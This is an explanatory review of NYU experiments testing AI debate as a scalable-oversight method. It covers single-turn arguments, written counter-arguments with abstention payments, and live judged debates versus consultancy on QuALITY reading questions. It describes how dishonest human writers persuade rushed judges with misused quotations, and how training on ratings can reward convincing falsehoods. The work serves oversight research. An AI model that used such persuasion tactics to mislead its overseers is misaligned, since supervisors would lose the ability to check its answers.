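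They discarded questions where no wrong option qualified. The second criterion is noisy. Pang and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed on the best distractor and got a median of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The team advertised for writers on Upwork, a freelancing site, tested 24 applicants and kept the best 14. Each writer read a text and then argued for one assigned answer option on each of about 14 questions. Arguments were limited to 500 characters. Writers had to support each one with one to three snippets copied from the text, each at most 250 characters long and cited by number. About half of the assigned options were correct, and the team did not tell the writers which ones, though anyone who had just read the whole text could usually tell.

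Writers earned $18 per text plus a bonus for every judge they persuaded. The bonus was $0.10 for a correct answer and $0.50 for an incorrect one, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. If seven judges in ten choose the correct answer, the honest writer's bonus averages 7 cents per judge and the dishonest writer's 15 cents, so dishonest writers had good reason to try hard. After each round, writers saw how many judges had chosen their answer and could adjust their style. The team released a dataset of 2,944 arguments on 112 texts. Half the arguments defend correct answers, and each argument has an average of 2.4 snippets.

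One question asks what clearly showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct option is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar. The writer defending it quoted a passage showing his confusion when a woman there recognises his space pin. The wrong option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending it argued that Pond cares little for status symbols, and quoted a line about how he would have preferred a more tangible reward.

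### Judging against the clock

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. Three of them judged each question. They had unlimited time to read the question and the two options before starting a timer. For the next 90 seconds they could see the full text, along with the snippets and arguments if their condition included them. Clicking a snippet took them to its highlighted place in the text. When the time ran out, everything except the question and options disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to pick an answer. The team counted a missing answer as wrong. Workers learned immediately whether they were right.

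Each task paid $0.15, plus $0.40 for a correct answer. Parrish and colleagues hoped that low base pay and a large bonus would discourage guessing, but a worker who guessed at random between the two answers could finish in a few seconds and still earn $0.35 per task on average. A worker who was right 70% of the time averaged $0.43.

The catch trials probably did more to keep workers attentive. About one task in ten was a catch trial with an easy answer. For instance, when snippets or arguments were shown, the wrong option came with text from a different question. Workers who had attempted at least five catch trials and got fewer than 60% right could not continue. Only 6.2% of workers failed, and the median worker got 88.9% right. Most workers were evidently paying some attention, although a person can notice that an argument is about the wrong question without following its reasoning.

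### What the snippets and the arguments added

The workers alternated between three conditions, and nobody judged the same question in more than one:

- **Passage:** the judge sees only the full text.
- **Passage and snippets:** the judge also sees the quotations that both writers selected.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments:** the judge sees everything, including what the writers said about their quotations.

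Adding snippets to the passage shows how much it helps when someone who knows the story points to the relevant places, and adding arguments to the snippets shows whether the writers' reasoning helps further.

Parrish and colleagues give accuracy separately for each way in which a wrong option could qualify, with no overall figure per condition.

| Who had picked out the wrong option | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
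| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups of annotators | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Only those with 45 seconds | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Only those who had read the text | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5 points in every row. The study reports no significance test for these differences, so they are only weak evidence that arguments reduce accuracy, but they are much better evidence against a large benefit. The released questions alone, with three judges each, come to about 4,400 answers per condition, so a gain of several points would have been hard to miss.

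People who read the whole text answer about 90% of four-option questions correctly. Judges scored far lower even in the best condition. In the first row of the table, the snippets closed roughly a quarter of that gap.

The result is slightly more favorable to debate than the paper's title suggests. Judges benefited from the evidence that two opposing writers selected, even though each writer chose snippets to win and half of the writers were defending a wrong answer. The judges didn't benefit from the writers' commentary on that evidence. The experiment can't show whether two opposing writers are better than one, because no condition gave the judge only one side.

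The response times suggest that many judges barely read the arguments. The median was 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Bowman estimates that reading about 5,000 words takes around 20 minutes. At that speed, two arguments near the character limit would take about 40 seconds, but judges who had them spent only 3 seconds longer than judges who had only snippets. They either skimmed the arguments or read less of everything else.

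In a paid survey, 91 workers who had done at least ten tasks in each condition described their strategies. Of these, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and 19 gave answers that fit neither group. Those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate whenever snippets were available, whereas reading the arguments made no significant difference. But the workers chose what to read, so the snippet readers may just have been more careful.

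Nearly a quarter of the workers therefore mistrusted the arguments, which is reasonable when one argument in each pair defends a wrong answer. But a judge who responds by ignoring both arguments is no longer judging a debate, which Parrish and colleagues had not intended.

Judges also had preferences unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. Ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and when they could see the arguments, each extra snippet added 4.2 points. Correct and incorrect arguments did not differ significantly in length, so favouring the longer one did not help judges find the correct answer. Practice didn't help judges use the arguments better either. Their accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, but the rise was similar in all three conditions.

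### Time as a substitute for expertise

In this experiment, the judge differs from the debaters mainly in having less time to read. The setup is a fair model of a busy supervisor who could check an answer but can't spend 20 minutes on it, though a poor one of someone who couldn't check the answer in any amount of time, such as a layperson listening to two physicists.

Michael and colleagues suspect that judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from reading the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. Consistent with this, judges who saw only the story were right 62–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Michael and colleagues' own debates, judges could not see the story and had no time limit.

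The time limit is meant to stop judges from learning the story, but it also stops them from thinking about the arguments. Two arguments and six snippets at full length come to 2,500 characters, or about 400 words, which would take more than 90 seconds to read at Bowman's speed and leave no time for the story. In the later *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges had no time limit, and the better half of them spent a median of 73 seconds on the writers' material before seeing the story. Bowman thought single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, but judges can't be that careful when they are rushed.

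Parrish and colleagues tested whether the limit was too tight by trying 60, 90 and 120 seconds in pilot rounds, and found almost no difference. The small gains from extra time were largest for judges who saw only the passage, and accuracy was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. They concluded that too little reading time probably wasn't the main reason the arguments failed, though they said even 120 seconds may be too short.

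Pay might also explain the pilot results. Workers earned money per task, so finishing early raised their hourly pay, and most workers in the main experiment answered before the 90 seconds were up. A longer limit makes no difference to workers who would finish early anyway. The pilots therefore don't show how well judges would do with more time and a reason to use it.

### A choice with no confidence attached

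Each judge picked one of two options, so a judge who was 51% sure left the same record as one who was 99% sure. The debate would have helped if the arguments had moved every judge who was right from 55% to 90% confidence, and it would have done harm if they had made the mistaken judges more confident, but accuracy would be the same in either case as long as no judge's choice changed.

Bowman and his colleagues already accepted that debate would fail on some questions. They wanted to know whether it tends to "fail gracefully", meaning that every outcome is either correct or a draw. This experiment didn't allow draws. A judge who couldn't decide had to guess, because a blank answer counted as a mistake and forfeited any chance of the bonus.

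Having three judges per question helps a little. Judges given the passage and snippets had the highest share of questions that all three got right, and the highest share that at least two got right. But agreement among three judges doesn't reliably show how sure each one was. Michael and colleagues later asked each judge for a probability instead, so a judge who found a debate confusing could stay close to 50%.

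### Two separate arguments are not yet a debate

The two writers worked independently, and neither responded to the other. Parrish and colleagues give this as one reason the arguments may have misled some judges more than they helped them. They suggest that a debate may need counter-arguments that point out specific flaws in the other side's case, and that more than one turn might be necessary.

On the Si Pond question, the honest writer had no chance to object that wanting a more tangible reward is hardly humble, or that the quotation doesn't describe how Pond behaved at the banquet. A judge with 90 seconds might well miss both points. Without refutations, the experiment could not test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Michael and colleagues add that writers who never have to defend what they wrote have less reason to avoid false statements.

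Bowman took the result as only "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. In a comment on Bowman's post, Paul Christiano said he strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and that it would be significant evidence against debate if they couldn't.

Beth Barnes was less hopeful because she had tried debates about a short story herself. The debaters would disagree about whether the text implied something, and often they couldn't fully explain their reading, which came from a mixture of prior expectations, style and word choice. Another turn may not help a debater who can't say where a belief came from. In other cases the evidence is spread over many quotations that each prove very little, and the honest debater has to judge how much they prove together. Barnes still guessed that the problem in this experiment was simply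 that the debates were too short.

Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that one extra turn is enough. The NYU group's follow-up added written counter-arguments and again found no improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared one-turn and two-turn debates between trained language models and found judges equally accurate on both. Bowman had expected more turns to make debates easier for an imperfect judge, especially one with some influence over the course of the debate, but neither comparison tested judges with that influence.

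## Written counter-arguments, repeated judgments and paid abstention, 2022

The arguments in the single-turn study may have failed because nobody answered them. In a follow-up later that year, Parrish and colleagues hired people to write replies to the existing arguments, then showed both to new judges. Judges gave a verdict on each question before reading the replies and another after, and they could abstain when unsure and still earn a bonus. The replies made almost no difference to accuracy.

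### Hiring people to write replies

The team advertised on Upwork, looking for self-described content writers. It asked applicants about their experience of explaining test answers and of persuasive writing, particularly about fiction. It invited 15 of the 32 applicants to a paid trial, and 14 took part. It then hired the best 10 according to the paper's main text, or the best 12 according to the appendix. At most 12 people wrote all the counter-arguments, so the results depend a good deal on how well they argued.

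In the trial, each applicant wrote 15 counter-arguments about one story. Two graders scored every counter-argument from 1 to 5 on three scales:

| Score | How convincing it is | What its snippets do | How well it addresses the other argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Absurd, easy to rule out | Weaken it | Not at all |
| 2 | Plausible but unlikely | Nothing, they are irrelevant | A little, but unclearly |
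| 3 | Fairly convincing to a reader with limited information | Stay on topic without adding anything useful | Clearly, but with only a vague mention of a weakness |
| 4 | Convincing even to a reader who sees the story | Stay on topic and give some support | Clearly, naming a weakness without evidence |
| 5 | Strongly convincing even to a reader who sees the story and the other argument | Add useful support | Clearly, naming a relevant weakness with evidence |

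The 12 writers in the appendix averaged 3.9, and none averaged below 3.3. Only the last column measures how well a writer finds fault with someone else's argument, the skill that separates a debate from two independent essays. Because the team ranked applicants on their combined scores, a persuasive writer could get the job without being especially good at this.

### The writing task

Writers received stories in sets of six, with 10 to 14 questions per story. The screen showed the story on the left and the questions on the right. For each question, a writer could open both answer options and read the arguments and snippets from the single-turn study, but replied to only one argument. This was always the argument for option A in the first half of the list and the argument for option B in the second half, which made it harder to reply to the wrong argument by mistake.

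Writers were instructed to respond to the assigned argument, not merely to answer the question or make a separate case for the other option. They could add snippets from the story, whereas the original writers had to supply at least one.

Most writers said they spent about an hour on each story. Reading it would take about 20 minutes, leaving roughly three or four minutes for each counter-argument. That is enough time to notice that an opponent has misread a quotation, but hardly enough to search 5,000 words for the best evidence against an interpretation.

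Writers worked in two rounds. Between rounds, they could look up how many of the three judges on each question had ended up on their side.

### Paying for persuasion and for doubt

Writers on the correct side earned a bonus for each judge who chose the correct answer. Writers on the incorrect side again earned a larger bonus, and this time they also earned it when a judge abstained.

| | Original arguments | Counter-arguments |
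| --- | --- | --- |
| Base pay per story | $18 | $18 |
| Bonus per judge, correct side | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Bonus per judge, incorrect side | $0.50 | $0.75, including judges who abstained |
| Judges per question | 5 | 3 |
| Average bonus per story | $7.43 | $7.20 |
| Estimated hourly pay after Upwork's fee | $21.04 | just over $20 |

In both studies, base pay made up about 70% of a writer's income and did not depend on the judges. An honest writer earned another 20 cents for each additional judge they convinced, about what the job paid for half a minute of work. Writers who cared mainly about money had little reason to spend extra time on a counter-argument, though dishonest writers had more reason than honest ones.

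The rule about abstentions changes what a dishonest writer should try to achieve. Let *c* be the share of judges who choose the correct answer, *w* the share who choose the wrong one and *a* the share who abstain. Per judge, the two writers can expect:

- honest writer: 0.20*c*
- dishonest writer: 0.75(*w* + *a*) = 0.75(1 − *c*)

The dishonest writer's bonus depends only on how many judges fail to choose the correct answer. If, out of ten judges, seven choose the correct answer, two choose the wrong one and one abstains, the honest writer averages 14 cents per judge and the dishonest writer 22.5 cents. A third of the dishonest writer's bonus comes from the judge who abstained.

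Making a judge doubt a true answer is probably easier than making them believe a false one, and dishonest writers earned the same for either. A dishonest writer could therefore do well by making the question seem unclear. For a supervisor, a judge who abstains is a much smaller problem than one who is wrong, so writers paid only for wrong verdicts might have been more dangerous than these.

The feedback likewise counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so writers could not tell whether they had deceived a judge or only confused one. It also did not distinguish a judge who leaned slightly towards the correct answer from one who was certain of it.

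The team based both bonuses and feedback on verdicts that pilot judges gave after looking at the story. Writers therefore earned a bonus for a dishonest counter-argument only if it still persuaded judges who had done some checking against the text.

### An exchange about an alien ship

*The Snare* (Smith, 1956) is about four people on the Moon who walk into an alien ship, which shuts its door and sets off for its makers' planet. The machine that runs the ship tells them its masters only want to question and examine them. One of them, Kane, gets drunk and beats his fists against a wall until the machine begs him to stop, because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. The next day Kane threatens to kill everyone on board, and the machine agrees to take them back to the Moon.

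Parrish and colleagues publish the full exchange on one of this story's questions, which asks for the ship's main concern. The correct option is delivering the passengers unharmed to its master, and the incorrect one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters pursuing them.

The original argument for the correct option is based on the machine's plea to Kane and its surrender when he threatens to kill everyone. Its last point is that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The machine has more than one master and wants its captives unharmed, and the original argument for the incorrect option is that this is typical of bounty hunters.

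In the dishonest counter-argument, the writer calls the honest one deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent. The writer describes the masters as "likely bounty hunters from context clues" and says they set a trap to catch these specific people, citing the phrases "The end of the line" and "like rabbits in a snare".

Neither quotation supports the claim. In Smith's story, Kane says "The end of the line" when he reaches a blank wall at the end of a corridor. The rabbits come from his explanation that the aliens left the ship on the Moon thousands of years ago to catch whichever humans eventually arrived, so the aliens can't have had these four in mind.

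In the honest counter-argument, the writer repeats that the story contains no bounty hunters and adds that the aliens want to study the passengers, quoting the machine's promise not to harm them. The writer also claims that nobody ever refers to the passengers as captives. Nobody uses that word, but the claim is misleading because Kane complains that they will be prisoners.

The first honest argument already contained the best point against the bounty hunters, so the honest counter-argument added little. The dishonest counter-argument added two misused quotations, which no honest writer had a chance to expose. A judge could expose them by clicking on the quotation about the end of the line, which scrolled the story to the corridor.

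### Whether writers answered the argument

The bonus depended only on which answer the judges chose, so writers could ignore the instructions and simply improve the original argument for their own side. To check for this, the team picked four stories at random, and two members read each story and rated all the arguments about it. They found that 90% of the counter-arguments for the correct answer and 85% of those for the incorrect answer clearly responded to the assigned argument.

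They also rated quality from 1 to 10, where 10 meant that the rater could not think of a better argument for that side.

| | Correct side | Incorrect side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original arguments | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Counter-arguments | 7.9 | 7.1 |

On this scale, a false argument can score well if it is close to the best available lie. The two raters differed by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average, more than any gap in the table, so the ranking is not very reliable. They had also just read the story, which made it hard for them to guess how an argument would persuade someone who hadn't. But the ratings make it unlikely that the counter-arguments failed simply because the writers were careless or ignored their instructions.

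### Choosing the judges

The team switched from Mechanical Turk to Upwork to recruit judges, mainly so that judges would finish whole batches of work. The 144 applicants wrote a few sentences on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The team rated 56 as strong hires and chose the 32 with the most relevant experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

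These 32 took part in a pilot in which they gave three verdicts on each question:

1. They read the original arguments and snippets, or only the snippets, with no time limit and no access to the story.
2. They read the counter-arguments and their snippets, or only the new snippets, and could still not see the story.
3. They looked at the story for up to five minutes.

The team kept the 16 judges who performed best on the third verdict. This is a sensible way to find careful readers, but it favours people who are good at finding answers in a text. They may not be the best at weighing arguments about a text they can't see, and they may need arguments less than other people do.

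The pilot also determined the time limit for each verdict in the main task. Among the 16 selected judges, the median time was 73 seconds for the first verdict, 56 for the second and 117 for the third. Three quarters of the first verdicts took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of the third took at most 195. These two times add up to just under five minutes, which became the limit.

In the main task, judges could see the story from the start and gave only two verdicts, one with the original material and one after the counter-arguments. The comparison condition again showed the snippets without the arguments. Because the single-turn study had already found that snippets help, the team did not include a condition with the story alone.

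Asking the same judge twice lets researchers see how the replies change that judge's mind, without differences between judges affecting the comparison. But the second verdict also comes after more time with the story, and judges may be reluctant to change a position they have already taken. The snippets-only condition helps separate these effects from the effect of the replies, because its judges also gave two verdicts and had the same extra time.

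### What each position on the slider paid

Judges recorded their verdict on a slider with seven positions. It started in the middle, which meant abstaining, and a judge could move it one, two or three steps towards either answer to show increasing confidence. The team used two payment schemes, one after the other. These are the bonuses in dollars:

| Verdict | First scheme | Second scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
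| Correct, three steps | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Correct, two steps | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| Correct, one step | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Abstain | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Wrong, one step | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Wrong, two steps | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| Wrong, three steps | −0.60 | −0.55 |

To see what a judge should do, let *p* be the probability the judge gives to the answer that seems more likely. Under the first scheme, the expected bonuses are:

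- abstain: 0.15
- one step: 0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.35*p* − 0.05
- two steps: 0.45*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.75*p* − 0.30
- three steps: 0.60*p* − 0.60(1 − *p*) = 1.20*p* − 0.60

Moving one step is better than abstaining when 0.35*p* − 0.05 is greater than 0.15, that is, when *p* is above 0.20/0.35, or about 57.1%. Setting the expected bonuses of each pair of neighbouring options equal gives the other switching points. Under the second scheme, the three expected bonuses for choosing an answer are 0.52*p* − 0.17, 0.73*p* − 0.33 and *p* − 0.55, and abstaining pays 0.20.

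| The judge should move to | First scheme | Second scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | above 57.1% | above 71.2% |
| Two steps | above 62.5% | above 76.2% |
| Three steps | above 66.7% | above 81.5% |

Parrish and colleagues give slightly higher figures. They say judges should abstain unless they are at least 60% sure under the first scheme or 75% under the second, and should choose the strongest position only if they are at least 70% or 85% sure, respectively. Their figures are higher because they calculated the expected bonuses only at multiples of 5%. Under the first scheme, abstaining still pays more at 55% and one step pays more at 60%, so 60% was the first value they tried at which a judge should answer. The other three figures were rounded up in the same way.

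The slider captures little of the judge's confidence. Under the first scheme, the one-step and two-step positions together cover less than ten percentage points of confidence, and every judge who is more than two thirds sure should move the slider all the way to the end. A judge who is 70% sure and one who is 99% sure should therefore choose the same position. The second scheme raises this threshold to about 82%. The slider works fairly well for separating judges who should abstain from judges who should answer, but it is a cruder measure of calibration than the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues later used.

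### Why judges rarely abstained

Under the first scheme, judges abstained on only about 7 or 8% of questions and reported more confidence than the team expected. The team offered judges $5 to answer a survey about the pilot, and 28 responded. Several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive. Others thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct, which would make abstaining look like a failure to do the job.

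The payments gave judges little reason to abstain. A judge with no idea which answer is right would average 12.5 cents by moving one step at random and 15 cents by abstaining. Many people would give up 2.5 cents to avoid looking indecisive. The pilot may have made this worse, since judges who had just gone through a selection round could easily suspect that abstaining would count against them. The team later assured them that abstaining a lot would not disqualify anyone.

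Overconfidence has a similar effect even on a judge who cares only about the bonus. A judge who feels 70% sure expects 24 cents from the strongest position, and so has good reason to choose it. If such judgments are right only 55% of the time, the real average is 6 cents, less than the 15 cents for abstaining. A payment scheme can make honest reporting worthwhile, but it can't correct judges who misjudge their own reliability. Feedback might do that over time, and in the main task judges learned their bonus for each question right after the second verdict.

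Under the second scheme, a random one-step guess cost judges 11 cents relative to abstaining. The team told judges about the change and reminded them that abstaining was far better than being wrong. Abstentions rose to between 20 and 26%.

The judges also described how they decided. Most looked for the argument that made the most sense, or for logical inconsistencies. Many relied on the snippets, more to rule out an answer than to confirm one. Several preferred the more detailed answer, which a dishonest writer can exploit by writing more.

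### Results

The table gives the percentage of verdicts of each kind. The last column is the share that were correct after leaving out abstentions.

| Payment scheme | Besides the story, judges saw | Verdict | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Snippets | 1st | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 81.4 |
| First | Snippets | 2nd | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
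| First | Snippets and arguments | 1st | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 | 78.1 |
| First | Snippets and arguments | 2nd | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 77.7 |
| Second | Snippets | 1st | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 82.2 |
| Second | Snippets | 2nd | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83.0 |
| Second | Snippets and arguments | 1st | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 82.0 |
| Second | Snippets and arguments | 2nd | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 82.9 |

Comparing how much each group improved between its two verdicts isolates the effect of the counter-arguments. Under the first scheme, the share of correct verdicts did not change for judges who saw only snippets and fell by 0.6 points for those who also read arguments. Under the second scheme, it rose by 3.4 points with snippets alone and by 4.1 with arguments as well. Most of that rise must come from something other than the text of the counter-arguments, such as the additional snippets or the extra time with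 the story. The counter-arguments themselves account for a loss of 0.6 points under the first scheme and a gain of 0.7 under the second.

Under the first scheme, judges did slightly worse overall with the arguments than without them. They chose the wrong answer about 3 percentage points more often, and were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently correct. Under the second scheme, the arguments reduced correct verdicts by 2 to 3 percentage points, but judges abstained more often instead of making more errors.

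The team tested the differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge with themselves under different conditions. It had a 2 × 2 × 2 design: arguments or no arguments, first or second verdict, and first or second payment scheme. With abstentions excluded, no factor or combination of factors had a significant effect on how often judges were right.

The team also ran the analysis on all seven slider positions and found that the payment scheme had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, *p* < 0.01). F is the variation associated with the payment scheme divided by the variation expected from the judges' own inconsistency. The 12 is normally one less than the number of people in a design like this, so the analysis probably covered 13 of the 16 judges. Judges stayed in the middle more often when they were paid more to do so, which confirms that they respond to money.

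Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when the stakes are low and none when they are high. That would mean the effect of arguments depends on the payment scheme, but the analysis found no such interaction. The analysis also doesn't support the paper's warning that debate is "potentially harmful to human accuracy". The results under the first scheme are in that direction, but the difference can't be distinguished from noise.

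Whether the second scheme was better depends on how bad an error is. Among judges who saw arguments, it reduced wrong answers on the second verdict from 20.7% to 13.3% and correct answers from 72.2% to 64.7%. The two drops are almost equal, so the answers that judges stopped giving had been right only about half the time. If the questions in the two periods were equally hard, judges had been guessing on these under the first scheme and should have abstained even then. The result was much worse for judges without arguments, who lost 8.1 points of correct answers to avoid 3.8 points of errors. Judges who saw arguments may have been better at recognising when they were guessing, or they may just have had more guesses to withdraw.

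Even a supervisor who worries mainly about errors would have little reason here to prefer the arguments. On the second verdict under the second scheme, judges with arguments were wrong 0.4 points less often than judges without them, but also right 2.0 points less often. At those rates, the arguments would be worth having only if a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as a correct one did good. The 0.4-point difference is also too small to rely on.

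### Other explanations for the null result

Thirteen judges is a small sample for detecting a difference of two or three points, particularly when the judges vary in how well they read and how readily they abstain. The study gives fairly good evidence that these counter-arguments did not produce a large improvement, but it can't show whether they helped or hurt slightly.

The payment schemes are harder to compare than the other conditions because the team changed them partway through and did not assign them at random. By the time the second scheme began, judges had more practice, more feedback on their mistakes and a message urging them to abstain. The rise in abstention was so large and sudden that it probably came from the change, but the small differences in accuracy between the two periods could have several causes. Comparisons between judges with and without arguments avoid this problem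 if they stay within one payment scheme.

The debates also ended after one reply. A newly hired writer answered somebody else's argument, and nobody could respond. In the alien-ship example, an honest debater with one more turn could have pointed out that "The end of the line" refers to a corridor. A dishonest writer who expected such a response might not have used the quotation. Michael and colleagues think this is one reason their longer debates turned out differently.

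Some of the questions may not have had a clear enough answer to debate. The raters found two broad kinds of question when they reviewed the arguments. On some, one answer was false, so the honest writer could point to the facts while the dishonest writer had to lie or quote out of context. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and on these the two sides looked much more evenly matched. Several raters thought both answers to these questions could be correct, with one only better or more complete.

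Pang and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases from QuALITY by dropping any question that most annotators considered ambiguous or unanswerable. Individual annotators still objected to about 7% of the hard questions that remained. The debate experiments then used the most tempting of three wrong options for each question, which probably made arguable cases more common. A judge who stays undecided on such a question after a good counter-argument may have understood the debate well, but is scored as having failed to find the answer. Parrish and colleagues suspect that these questions make reading comprehension especially difficult for debate, and suggest that highly technical tasks might suit it better.

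Judges could also read the story. In the two-turn study they had up to five minutes for each verdict, or ten minutes in total, though Michael and colleagues give the limit as 90 seconds for both of these earlier studies. Ten minutes is about half the time it takes to read the whole story, and judges could use the snippets to find where to look. Without any arguments, judges who chose an answer were right 81 to 83% of the time. The practical ceiling on hard questions is about 90%, so arguments could have added at most about ten points.

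Judges depended more on the debaters in the pilot than in the main task. For their first two verdicts in the pilot, they saw arguments and quotations but not the story, and had no time limit. The team used the pilot to choose judges and set the time limit. In the main task, judges had the story and could check a disputed quotation without relying on either debater.

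## Live debates in which the judge asks questions and decides when to stop, 2023

In 2022 the judges could look up a disputed quotation in the story. Michael and colleagues, who worked in the same group at New York University, instead showed judges only the passages that the debaters quoted. These judges could question both debaters between rounds, and they ended the debate when they had heard enough. They reached the right answer in 84% of debates between people, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

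### How a debate ran

The questions came from QuALITY-HARD and were about science-fiction stories. The team kept only questions that every annotator working without a time limit had answered correctly. They dropped any that annotators thought could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, because a single quotation might have ended the debate. The wrong answer was the one that annotators had most often named as the best distractor.

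A debate went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states a credence in each, meaning the probability that it is the correct one.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new credences, then either ends the debate or continues it.
4. If it continues, debater A writes a reply, then debater B does, and the judge takes another turn as in step 3.

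The judge received both speeches of a round together. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so a judge who saw each speech as it came in could have guessed from the delay who was lying.

A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and listed them in story order to help the judge piece the plot together. Two debaters who used their full quotation allowance revealed 1.8% of an average story per round. Debaters could see the judge's credences and comments, so they knew which of their arguments weren't working.

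Most of these rules came from pilots in the autumn of 2022. The team first tried debates without a judge's turn, in which the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point to the judge's satisfaction, and some argued the same point over and over. Nobody cleared up judges' basic confusions. Honest debaters also tended to stop too early, because having read the story made the right answer seem more obvious than it was.

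The debaters wrote their openings simultaneously so that neither could frame the whole discussion and a dishonest debater had to commit to an account before seeing the honest one. They took turns in later rounds because this was easier for the judge to follow.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience in Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

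### The price of another round

When the debate ended, the judge received a score:

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge scores −0.01 for giving the correct answer 99% credence, −1 for 50% and −6.64 for 1%.

Like the rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted for debaters in 2020, this is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge thinks answer A has probability *q* of being correct but states *p*. The expected score is

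*q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*) − 0.05*t*

For any fixed *t*, this is highest when *p* = *q*. The penalty makes no difference to the choice of *p*, since it is the same whatever the judge states. The cost of stating *p* instead of *q* is

*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. A judge who is 80% sure but reports 95% expects to lose 0.20 bits, the same as the penalty for four extra rounds.

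At 80% credence, the judge's expected loss is 0.72 bits. Another round adds a penalty of 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce that loss to 0.67 bits or less, the expected loss at 82.4% credence.

That bar is higher than it looks, because judges can't plan on becoming more confident in the answer they already favour. If they expected that, they should be more confident now. The next speeches may move them in either direction, and only their expected loss should fall. For a judge at 80%, a round that is equally likely to leave them at 70% or 90% reduces the expected loss by 0.047 bits, slightly less than the penalty for the round. That judge should therefore continue only if the next round is likely to move their credence by a little more than ten points in either direction.

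Michael and colleagues used a similar calculation to choose the penalty. They note that when a judge is at 90% confidence, a rise of two percentage points is enough to offset it, so they expected judges to continue until they were very confident or quite sure that more debate would be useless.

Each debater's reward was log₂ of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. There was no penalty for length, because one would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. The game isn't zero-sum, unlike the one in the 2018 proposal. If the judge ends at 50%, both debaters get −1, but at 99% to 1% they get −0.01 and −6.64. A debater should therefore prefer a certain 50% to an even chance of 99% or 1%. Raising the judge's credence in a losing answer from 1% to 10% gains the loser 3.3 bits and loses the winner only 0.14. The rule rewards a losing debater generously for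 creating some doubt, much like the 2022 study's payments to dishonest writers when judges abstained.

Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score. Scores only determined places on three leaderboards, for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, so a judge who didn't care much about the leaderboard had little reason to make the effort of another round.

### Questioning a single expert

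In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge sees the same two answers but talks to only one expert. This consultant gets 1,500 characters per turn, including 500 of quotation, so that a round contains as much text as a round of debate. The judge again asks questions and decides when to stop.

Consultancy is meant as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't distinguish a true answer from a convincing one, the training rewards convincing answers. Consultancy differs in making the expert argue for a falsehood half the time, which keeps the starting odds even, as in a debate. An ordinary assistant might be right far more often, so outperforming consultancy doesn't necessarily mean outperforming the assistants people use.

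Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on the same question, which they selected because the difference between the two was so clear. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

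The consultant had to defend the wrong answer and had a strong quotation for it, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked for a summary of the plot, the beginning and end of the story, and the evidence a supporter of the other answer would cite. After 11 rounds, the judge gave up and assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer. The consultant had mentioned that the police arrested the Cubans, but never quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves their invoice in a stolen car.

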